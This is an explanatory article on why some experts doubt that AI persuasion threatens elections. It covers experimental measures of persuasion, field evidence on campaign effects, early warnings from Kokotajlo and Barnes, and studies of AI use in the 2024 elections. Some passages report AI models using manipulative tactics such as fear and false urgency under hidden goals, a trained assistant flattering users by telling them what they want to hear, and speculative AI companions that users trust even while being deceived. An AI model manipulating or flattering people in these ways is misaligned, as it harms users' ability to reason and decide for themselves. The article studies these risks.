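# Scepticism about AI persuasion: why some experts call the concern misplaced, and what evidence would change their view

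## What is disputed and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion means using artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write messages and hold a conversation. Concern centres on elections and public debate, though some people also fear that an AI system could persuade humans to act on its behalf. Some researchers think the concern is exaggerated or aimed at the wrong thing.

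The dispute now centres on two findings that seem to conflict. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems shifted opinions further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did in text chats. But in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli reports looking for signs of such influence after the US midterm elections of November 2026 and finding none. Political analysts quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) also thought that AI-made advertisements had done little. Tadepalli accepts the experiments, as does Simon (2026) in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, who expects the effects to stay small because it is hard to get anyone's attention.

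### Capability, reach and harm

Nobody in that paragraph need be wrong, because the sentence "AI persuasion is dangerous" bundles together three claims:

- **Capability:** AI can change the beliefs or actions of people who engage with it.
- **Reach:** enough people encounter persuasive AI, and pay attention to it, for those changes to add up.
- **Harm:** the result is bad for the people persuaded or for their society.

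Claims about capability, reach and harm need different evidence. An experiment can show that a chatbot is capable of persuading people. Reach depends on how many people answer a chatbot's message and how long they stay in the conversation. To show harm, researchers have to work out what people would have believed without the chatbot, then argue that the change was for the worse.

A chatbot could shift the opinion of nearly everyone who talks to it for ten minutes and still decide very few elections, if only two voters in a thousand ever talked to it that long. If half the electorate did, it would have reach as well, but voters might be better off if its mostly accurate arguments replaced misleading leaflets. A person can therefore fully accept the claim about capability and deny the claims about reach and harm.

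Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran the contest between AI and human experts, warn that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in the hands of whoever controls the best systems. But they also write that superlative ability "does not imply limitless reach", and that AI could leave citizens better informed, depending on how accurate it is compared with the advocacy it displaces. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, is more worried about a loss of trust in institutions that use AI carelessly.

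### Persuasion and manipulation

Whether persuasion does harm depends partly on how it works. The most useful definitions come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influencing what someone believes or does in a way they could, at least in theory, resist. This separates it from coercion, which uses irresistible incentives such as a threat of violence, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

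Persuasion in this sense can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which means causing someone to believe something false, is one kind of manipulation, but a manipulator can also exploit someone's emotions without lying.

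Rational persuasion and manipulation are distinct in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues admit that they are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites good medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body. Rational persuasion also doesn't guarantee a good result. Someone might have sound reasons for giving a child a nutritious meal but not know that the child is allergic to it.

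*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. On this account, manipulation always does process harm because it tries to bypass a person's reasoning. It does outcome harm only if it succeeds and the resulting change goes against the person's interests.

Definitions of "persuasion" vary. Simon uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) argues for a wider sense that includes both, since a person or an AI system instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix the two. Experimenters more or less need the wider sense, because a change in someone's rating looks the same whether good evidence or a scare story produced it.

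Researchers have to examine the conversations to learn how a model persuades people. Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search their conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. When the persuading model was instructed to use such tactics, 30.3% of its responses contained at least one. When it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, 8.8% did. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so the size of a persuasive effect does not reliably show whether a model used manipulation or honest argument.

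### How a persuasion experiment works

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used the design that most of this debate relies on in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study of 76,977 British adults. Paid participants, recruited online, first rated their agreement with a set of statements about one political issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in their own words. A computer then assigned them to groups at random.

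People in the treatment group chatted by text with a model instructed to argue for a particular position. They had to stay for at least two turns (a turn is one message and its reply) and could continue for up to ten. On average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. Then they rated the same statements again.

The control group has no persuasive conversation, but in many experiments its members still chat with an AI about something neutral. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence views on policy, had its control group talk about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and simply using a chatbot might have changed participants' views on those. Comparing the two groups removes that influence from the measured effect, along with any change that comes from answering the same question twice.

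Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in party loyalty and stubbornness as much as in age. If their ratings differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the persuasive content is the likely cause. The persuasive effect is then a subtraction:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \text{mean final rating (treatment)} - \text{mean final rating (control)}$$

In practice researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

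The choice of control group changes what the result means. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards slanted towards one side. Their results therefore show what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material, and are not directly comparable with results from an experiment whose control group chatted about travel.

### What a ten-point effect means

In a hypothetical experiment, a thousand people discuss the statement "The city should charge cars to enter the centre" with a persuasive chatbot, while a thousand others talk to a chatbot about holidays. Both groups start with a mean rating of 40. Afterwards, the mean is 52 in the treatment group and 42 in the control group. The persuasive effect is the 10-point difference between them. Measuring only the treatment group's change would give 12 points, wrongly including the two-point rise that also occurred in the control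 group.

The table shows three ways in which the average of ten participants from the treatment group could rise by 10 points, leaving out the drift. A 10-point rise does not mean that the chatbot changed the minds of 10% of people.

| Rating before | Everyone moves a little | Mostly supporters grow keener | Some opponents switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
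| 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
| 35 | 45 | 35 | 55 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| 48 | 58 | 48 | 58 |
| 57 | 67 | 87 | 57 |
| 65 | 75 | 95 | 65 |
| 75 | 85 | 100 | 75 |
| **Mean: 40** | **50** | **50** | **50** |
| **Crossed from below 50 to above it** | **2 of 10** | **0 of 10** | **5 of 10** |

The average alone doesn't show which of these cases occurred. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

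Some researchers therefore count how many people switch sides. In the experiments comparing AI with human experts, AI moved ratings by about 14 points on average, and 48% of the people who had opposed the position supported it afterwards. The 48% covers only people who started as opponents, and some of them would probably have crossed the midpoint of the scale after any chat.

Akbulut and colleagues likewise distinguish a "flip", in which someone crosses 50, from a change that strengthens the person's existing view. They report each as an odds ratio, the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20 people in 100 flipped after a chat (odds of 20 to 80) and 10 in 100 flipped after reading cards (10 to 90), the odds ratio would be 2.25.

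Even when people switch sides on an issue, their votes may not change. Someone who comes to support a road charge may already back the party that proposed it, care far more about rents, or not vote.

### Attitudes and actions

Ratings measure attitudes, or what people say they think, while behavioural outcomes measure what people do. In the experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After the chat, participants could choose to sign on a separate website. The researchers counted only those who went to the site, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed a button to sign.

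In the second of their two studies, a persuasive chat raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points, meaning about 20 more in every 100 signed than in the control group. Researchers also use "percentage points" for movement along an attitude scale, and a reader who misses the difference will mistake a ten-point change in ratings for ten new supporters in every hundred.

Attitudes are easier to measure than actions, but changes in one may not predict changes in the other. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by comparing 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only 15 combinations, noise could hide a moderate correlation, but a second study of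 eight persuasion strategies also found no significant correlation.

Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The attitude results are therefore more relevant to a campaign that wants to convert opponents, and the signature results to one that wants to mobilise its supporters. The actions also took little effort, and signing a petition at the end of a paid survey is weak evidence about harder choices, such as whether to accept a vaccine.

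### Messages, conversations and time

Unlike a static message, which is a fixed text or advertisement, a conversation can answer the reader's objections. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model and others talked with the same model. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more persuasive with another. The gaps were 2.9 and 3.6 points, so the message had an effect of about 7 points and the conversation about 10.

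The distinction matters for the midterms because the advertisements that the analysts thought ineffective were static messages. Their failure is weak evidence against a claim about conversations.

Durability is the share of an effect that remains after weeks or months. Researchers measure it by asking the same people again. Since people who return may differ from those who do not, researchers have to compare the later effect with the immediate effect among only those who returned. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, AI's effect fell steeply, from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The remaining effect still counts against the suspicion that participants in such studies merely tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, because such politeness should not last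 for months.

None of these measures captures reach, meaning how many people would talk to the chatbot in the first place. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left after two turns without losing their fee, and most carried on, which suggests that they found the conversation interesting enough to continue. But they had signed up for a paid study, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would hold long political discussions with AI outside one. If a campaign sends its chatbot to 100,000 voters and 2,000 of them talk to it, a ten-point effect on those 2,000 raises the average among all 100,000 by 0.2 points, before any of the effect fades.

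## Before 2023: evidence that campaigns change few minds, and early warnings about AI

Scepticism about AI persuasion rests largely on research into older ways of changing minds. Campaigns have long paid for leaflets, phone calls, television advertisements and door-to-door canvassing, and political scientists have tried to measure the effects. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, note that the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion, and they regard it as mostly settled that such spending has weak effects. They saw this as reason enough to doubt, well before the 2024 elections, that AI would sway many voters.

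### Experiments on real campaigns

Researchers can learn little from election results alone about whether campaigning works, because campaigns spend most where the race is close. In a field experiment, they avoid this problem by randomly choosing which voters a real campaign will contact.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled the results of 40 earlier US studies, nearly all of them field experiments. In general elections, where voters choose between the parties' candidates, contact during the last two months changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess was that contact persuades one voter in 800, and they thought the evidence could support a figure of one in 175 at most.

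Few of those studies had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so Kalla and Broockman added nine of their own with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. In seven randomised studies, Working America invited voters by mail to take online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that nobody would connect the questions with a later visit. Canvassers then visited the people who had enrolled. They asked one group which issue mattered most to their family and described the candidates' records on it, and gave the other group an unrelated message. Only people who had come to the door, in either group, took the follow-up surveys. The other two studies, which weren't randomised, surveyed voters five times and compared changes among those canvassers had reached with changes among the rest.

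In the randomised experiments measured close to the 2016 election, the average effect was a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, give or take about two points. Across all the studies of personal contact, old and new, the average effect was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. Kalla and Broockman call this zero for practical purposes. A one-point effect would still fit the data and could decide a very close race, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigns can persuade large numbers of voters.

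The same canvassers did much better in other circumstances. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where all the candidates belonged to the same party, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. In late August 2016 they raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by roughly six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. In the earlier research, campaigns on ballot measures, in which people vote on a policy rather than a candidate, had an average effect of 3.2 points.

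A campaign can also fail because voters throw its leaflets away. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ruled out that explanation in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020) by showing advertisements to people who were taking a survey. They ran 59 experiments over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants and 49 real advertisements. The control group watched a car insurance advertisement. Political advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Both effects were measured right after participants watched the advertisement, before they had time to forget it.

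Defenders of advertising objected that experiments of this sort exposed people to too little advertising. One pollster compared them to giving someone a single potato chip and then checking their health. Two experiments tested much greater exposure, but they were published after 2022 and so were unavailable to the people who first warned about AI.

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in five closely contested states in 2020. Over eight months, the campaign showed people in the treatment group an average of 754 advertisements each. Average turnout didn't change. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people likely to favour Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 among those likely to favour Trump, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The experiment didn't directly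 measure persuasion, because it used official records that show who voted but not whom they voted for.

For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed all political advertisements from the feeds of some of their roughly 63,000 participants for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but had no power to block publication. Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of Trump. But campaigns showed most of the presidential advertisements to their own supporters, and nearly half were requests for donations, while only about a quarter were meant to persuade. Allcott and colleagues add that advertising might have more effect earlier in a campaign or in a less polarised country.

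A campaign could reasonably buy advertisements on the two platforms even though they hardly affect the result. According to a Cato Institute brief on the experiment, $1,000 of this advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes, while earlier research had put the figure for television at about six. The true number for the two platforms may be far lower than 30.

### Why the effects are so small

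Party loyalty explains much of why campaigns change few minds. Kalla and Broockman argue that most American voters now agree with their party on the issues they have opinions about, so a campaign can tell them little that would make them desert it. Campaigns have more effect in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Loyalty can also keep people from changing their vote after a belief has changed. Simon and Altay cite studies in which fact-checks corrected people's mistakes but barely affected their feelings about a candidate or how they meant to vote.

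Voters' attention is also limited, so someone who has learned nothing about a candidate from weeks of news coverage probably won't learn anything from a leaflet. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because Coppock and colleagues' participants did watch the advertisements, and Working America's canvassers spoke to voters in person.

These experiments can't be explained by another common theory, that rival campaigns have strong effects that cancel each other out, though that could be true of an election as a whole. A rival campaign doesn't know who is in the control group, so its replies reach the treatment and control groups alike, and a strong effect would still appear as a difference between them. Opposing messages probably weaken persuasion by leaving less for an advertisement to add. Advertisements often work by reminding voters of something, such as a candidate's record on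 jobs, and a voter who has heard from both sides already has most of the relevant considerations in mind. Kalla and Broockman think this is why early campaigning can work and why its effect fades once the election fills the news.

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more generally that humans evolved to be vigilant about what others tell them. If listeners had been easy to fool, speakers would have taken advantage of them until listening was no longer useful. People therefore compare a claim with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. Mass persuasion usually comes from strangers with an obvious motive, and it usually fails. Simon and Altay, who draw on Mercier, cite the example of public health, where urging people to quit smoking does little compared with raising the price of cigarettes. They suspect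 that belief in a gullible public survives partly because of the third-person effect, the tendency to think others are more easily influenced than oneself.

Mercier thinks vigilant people still change their minds when they hear good arguments, especially in discussions where they can raise objections, and when they have grounds to trust the speaker. His theory is therefore more reassuring about propaganda than about an AI system that argues well or has spent months earning someone's trust.

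### Cambridge Analytica and microtargeting

People had feared before that a new technology would overcome this resistance. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had acquired data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Most of these users had never taken the personality quiz that collected the data, but one of their Facebook friends had. The firm sold a form of microtargeting, which uses personal data to fit messages to individuals. It claimed it could infer people's personalities and send, for example, one advertisement to anxious people and another to outgoing ones. Many commentators concluded that this had helped Trump win.

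The misuse of data was real, but nobody produced good evidence that the method had changed many votes. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, examined material seized from the firm and concluded in 2020 that it had mostly used familiar techniques and widely available technology.

Microtargeting can be powerful only if different people respond very differently to the same message. Coppock and colleagues found little sign that they do. Advertisements had similarly small effects on Democrats, Republicans and independents, and there was no clear difference between advertisements that attacked a candidate and those that promoted one. The study compared broad groups rather than personality types, so its results don't rule out gains from finer targeting.

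Allcott and colleagues came closer to testing this fear. For one group of Facebook users, they removed only the political advertisements that campaigns had targeted using personal data, such as lists of customers or website visitors. By one definition, these made up 90% of the presidential advertisements. Removing them had no reliable effect on any main outcome. There was weak evidence that it slightly increased votes for Trump, but the researchers suspected this was due to chance, since removing all political advertisements had no such effect.

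The best case for targeting comes from Working America, which used field experiments as well as personal data. Early in the 2016 campaign it ran experiments to find out which kinds of voter its canvassers could persuade, then concentrated on those people in the final weeks. Kalla and Broockman think this probably worked, and they estimate a gain of 2.75 points in the presidential race in Ohio. But the evidence comes from the two studies without random assignment, the average effect across the races they measured was indistinguishable from zero, and they acknowledge that the apparent success may be a fluke. The method was also expensive, because finding persuadable voters required large experiments. AI might make such experiments far cheaper, a possibility discussed in some of the earliest warnings about AI persuasion.

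### The warnings of 2020 and 2021

One early warning was the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who labelled it speculation. He imagined existing tools gradually improving: software for testing propaganda, feeds that select what people read, and chatbots. In his subtitle, he asks about "AI takeover without takeoff or agency", meaning that people might lose control of their future without a sudden leap in AI or any AI system having its own goals. He suggested that better persuasion tools could cause this by strengthening ideologies until societies could no longer reason together.

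Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more detailed case in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) but conceded most of what the sceptics say. She wrote that political canvassing seems to have very small effects, that only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017, and that evolution should have left people with few weaknesses that a manipulator could easily exploit. She also warned that worries about persuasion are the kind that tend to get exaggerated.

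But Barnes thought the record reflected a shortage of personal attention. An AI company could give every voter a patient companion who talks with them daily, which a campaign can't do. She therefore thought AI might be better compared to an opinionated, charismatic spouse than to an advertisement. She described two products that could have such influence. One was a companion that users become emotionally attached to over some months. The other was an assistant so reliable on everyday matters, which users can check, that they also trust it on matters they can't check and let it filter their news.

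Her argument also responds to the evidence that persuasion fades. An AI system wouldn't have to convince people permanently in one go if they trusted it above other sources and came back before the effect wore off. Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough, given how little 754 advertisements did in 2020, so the argument depends on people trusting the system.

Barnes expected experimentation to be cheap as well. She calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which people would report their opinions. Developers could then train a model on the results. She admitted that what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe a month later or act on. Developers might also create persuasive systems by accident. An assistant trained to earn good ratings from its users may learn to tell them what they want to hear and so entrench the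 opinions they already have.

She estimated the probability that someone could build each system, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. She called her numbers "very made-up". She gave 30% each to the companion and the assistant. She gave 15% to a stronger AI system, one that half of people would come to trust over all other sources, at least for a few days, despite being warned that it may be lying to them. She thought the whole danger was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

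One reader replied that Barnes had concentrated on exotic cases. The reader argued that AI would be dangerous even without charming chatbots if it made censorship a hundred times cheaper and ordinary propaganda twice as effective.

Neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes had experiments on persuasive AI to cite. People also tend to marry those who already agree with them, which weakens the comparison with a spouse, and Barnes acknowledged that the influence of friends and partners is hard to measure. But they identified a gap in the sceptics' evidence, nearly all of which concerned brief contact from a stranger.

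### The exception: long conversations on the doorstep

Some of that brief contact was face-to-face conversation. Working America's canvassers asked voters what mattered to them, but close to the election these conversations had almost no effect on how people voted. So conversation doesn't always work when advertisements fail. Yet the researchers who showed this had already found a kind of conversation that did change minds.

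In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study suggesting that a short talk with a canvasser could lastingly change people's opinions of gay marriage. Broockman and Kalla tried to repeat the study and found problems with its data, and the journal retracted the paper after its first author admitted falsifying some of the details. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) recounts that the two then published their own experiment, which suggested that the original idea had been right.

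They ran it in Miami with a local group and the Los Angeles LGBT Center, which had organised the conversations in the retracted study. They aimed to reduce prejudice against transgender people through a method now known as deep canvassing. The canvassers asked voters for their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to see how that experience resembled those of transgender people. The conversation lasted about ten minutes. Voters in the control group talked about recycling instead.

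People who had the deep-canvassing conversation afterwards rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100, and were still more accepting three months later. In the first two surveys, however, they were no more likely than the control group to support a law against discrimination. A difference appeared only when the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. Unlike the effects of most political persuasion, that difference persisted after participants saw an advertisement attacking such laws.

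This was a single experiment, in which 501 people came to the door, and Broockman and Kalla couldn't tell which part of the conversation was responsible. People were also hard to reach. Canvassers set out to visit 1,825 voters who had already agreed to take surveys, and nearly three-quarters never came to the door. Each of the 56 canvassers could speak to only one person at a time, while a chatbot can talk to everyone who is willing at once.

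The Miami conversations differed from the ones that failed to win votes in 2016. They were about a group of people and a law rather than a choice between a Democrat and a Republican, and the canvassers spent much of the time asking voters about their own lives. No one could tell from research on advertisements whether talking to an AI system would be more like a ten-minute conversation in Miami or a canvasser's pitch for a Senate candidate in October.

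## 2023 to mid-2025: warnings about elections and the reply that they were overblown

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, politicians, technology executives and journalists were warning that such systems would disrupt elections. Nearly half the world's population would have the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. Many of the warnings concerned misinformation (false or misleading claims) and deepfakes (realistic images, videos or recordings made with AI). Others concerned persuasion through conversation. People often treated the two fears as one, but the elections mainly tested the fear of misinformation.

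### A flood of fakes, or a persuasive conversation

In Axios' *The 2024 presidential race is the AI election* (2023), Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted a campaign in which "you can't trust anything that you see or hear". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, warned of "tech-enabled Armageddon". In December 2023 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said "I expect a tsunami of misinformation" in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2023), but added that he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong. A few months later Hillary Clinton told a meeting at Columbia IGP, a Columbia University policy institute, that "anybody who's not worried is not paying attention".

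Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, worried more specifically about one-on-one persuasion. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked him whether organisations could use language models to make voters behave in particular ways, according to Scientific American's *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. Altman said this concerned him, and Fortune (2023) quoted him on the danger of "one-on-one interactive disinformation". In August he wrote that he was nervous about future elections, "at least until everyone gets used to it". Futurism reported that he expected "personalized 1:1 persuasion" to be powerful when combined with realistic AI-made media.

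Altman made his broadest prediction in a social media post of 25 October 2023, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces in full. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might have "some very strange outcomes". He gave no date, didn't say how far beyond human ability "superhuman" meant, and didn't mention elections. Two weeks later, Deschamps (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI’s effect on future elections*, quoted him as saying that nobody knew for sure how large the impact of personalised persuasion would be.

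By May 2024 he was separating the two fears himself. In Brookings' *Shifting Geopolitics in the Age of AI* (2024), the transcript of a public interview, he agreed that the predicted flood of misinformation hadn't arrived, though he thought it still might. He thought society had built up defences against "more of the same", and he was more worried about one-to-one persuasion that had never been possible before.

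### The reply of 2023

The best-developed reply to fears of a flood of AI misinformation appeared before the 2024 elections, so it was written without hindsight about them. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) considered the fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, higher in quality and more personalised, and argued that the effects would be modest at most.

The fear about quantity was that anyone could now produce false stories at almost no cost, so propagandists could drown out accurate news or leave people unsure what to believe. Simon, Altay and Mercier reply that demand limits how much misinformation people consume, and supply hardly matters. The internet already held far more false content than anyone read. Most people saw little of it, while a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions,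 sought it out. Conspiracy theories, for example, are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries. And because attention is limited, most new falsehoods would compete with old ones for an audience.

This reply assumes that people largely choose what they see, and that increasing the supply of content doesn't increase demand for it. Simon and Altay later wrote that flooding would be more worrying if people didn't know whom to trust or had little control over what reached them. They also thought AI content might matter more on subjects with little other information available. A further gap, which matters more for persuasion, is that people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes may come across political argument there without looking for it.

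The second fear is that AI will make misinformation more believable and harder to debunk. Simon, Altay and Mercier point out that propagandists have had Photoshop for decades and often don't use it, perhaps because a polished fake can look less authentic than a crude one. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved fakes. AI can also help honest journalists. The three calculate that, because people see so much more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for the gain to misinformation to outweigh the gain to reliable news. This seems to assume that one more accurate story cancels out one more false one, which is doubtful if the false story tells people the wrong date to vote.

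This reply rests on the assumption that people judge a claim more by its source and its fit with what they already think than by how real it looks. Simon and Altay argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC would have far more impact than a high-quality video shared by an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. AI can improve the video but can't easily make people trust whoever shares it. They concede two points that weaken the reply. Cheap, realistic content probably helps propagandists more than newsrooms, which have reputations to protect. And as language models become more accurate and more widely used, people are likely to start trusting the models themselves.

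The fear about personalisation updated the earlier one about Cambridge Analytica. AI could write a different message for every voter, which would be too expensive with human copywriters. Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that AI lowers the cost of writing a message but not the cost of getting people to see it. They add that microtargeting had a poor record, and that the models of the time had no data on the individuals they were writing for.

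That last point soon became outdated. By 2025, as Simon and Altay acknowledge, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had begun to remember users' preferences, and experiments had shown that models could guess people's location and occupation from their public posts. Simon and Altay still doubted that campaigns would benefit, because data about voters is often incomplete or old, no AI company had announced plans to let parties target its users, and tailored AI messages had not clearly outperformed generic ones.

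The point about delivery rests on the assumption that AI writes messages which then travel through advertising or social media. A chatbot that people already talk to delivers its own messages. In a footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered chatbots that pose as people, befriend users in large numbers and then feed them misinformation, but they called the idea "entirely speculative" and set it aside. That idea resembles both the companion Barnes had imagined in 2021 and the personal persuasion that worried Altman, so they didn't answer either of them.

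### What researchers found after the 2024 elections

The sceptics were mostly right about the flood of fakes. Simon and Altay gathered counts from many countries for *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025. Their sources included Meta, the fact-checking organisation Logically Facts, Britain's Alan Turing Institute and the News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation in the US campaign.

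| Where | What people counted | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| United Kingdom | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 cases |
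| EU and French elections | Viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 cases |

Much of the AI content that people did find wasn't meant to fool anyone. Indian campaigns used AI to translate speeches in a country with more than 22 languages, though they also used it for mudslinging. In Argentina's 2023 election, both main candidates used it to make flattering pictures of themselves and unflattering ones of each other. These pictures were either labelled as AI-made or unlikely to be mistaken for photographs. All the experts in a working group on the 2024 elections admitted at its last meeting that they had expected AI to play a bigger part.

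In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined each of the 78 uses of AI recorded by a *Wired* magazine project that tracked elections worldwide in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Another four were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed intended to improve campaign material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters.

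Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. Propagandists often chose crude methods anyway. In the News Literacy Project's collection, "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down footage or pictures taken out of context, outnumbered AI content by seven to one. Ten thousand fakes at a few hundred dollars each would still be expensive, so the cost comparison supports their argument only when combined with another of their premises, that propagandists struggle to distribute misinformation rather than to make it.

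In January 2024, an automated phone call used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to ask New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a human impersonator could have made the call almost as easily, because it played a fixed recording. The comparison would not extend to interactive calls, because an impersonator could not have held a separate conversation with every voter who answered.

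Some evidence from the elections also supported the warnings. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) lists real attempts to use AI for disinformation, foreign interference and discouraging people from voting. US intelligence agencies said in September 2024 that AI was speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but hadn't revolutionised them. The researcher Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed to have been quite effective at stirring up hostility between parties and reinforcing misleading impressions of candidates. If so, counting only changed votes would miss some of the damage.

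Slovakia's 2023 election was the best example of a vote that a deepfake might have decided. Two days before the vote, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate planning fraud spread widely, and he lost. Simon and Altay side with researchers who argue that distrust of institutions and sympathy for Russia explain both why the recording spread and why he lost. This explanation is plausible, but because nobody can rerun the vote without the recording, it is as hard to prove as the claim that the recording decided the election.

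### What the elections could not show

Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, objected that researchers had too little data to say whether AI had mattered. They and an association of American political consultants had tried to build an archive of AI use in US campaigns, but the consultants sent them very little, perhaps because voters dislike AI. Google and Meta require some political advertisers to disclose AI use, but neither included the disclosure in the data researchers can download and search. Assistants therefore had to scroll through advertisements looking for a small grey line reading "digitally created", and they ended up with 71 examples.

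Several similar projects had also found fewer than 100 each. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the Wired collection may be missing many entries. Agreement between small collections is less reassuring than it seems, because journalists and researchers tend to find the same well-publicised cases. Brennen and colleagues were just as critical of the early alarm, which they thought rested on very little evidence. As a simple remedy, they proposed that platforms add one column to their advertising data showing whether each political advertisement used AI.

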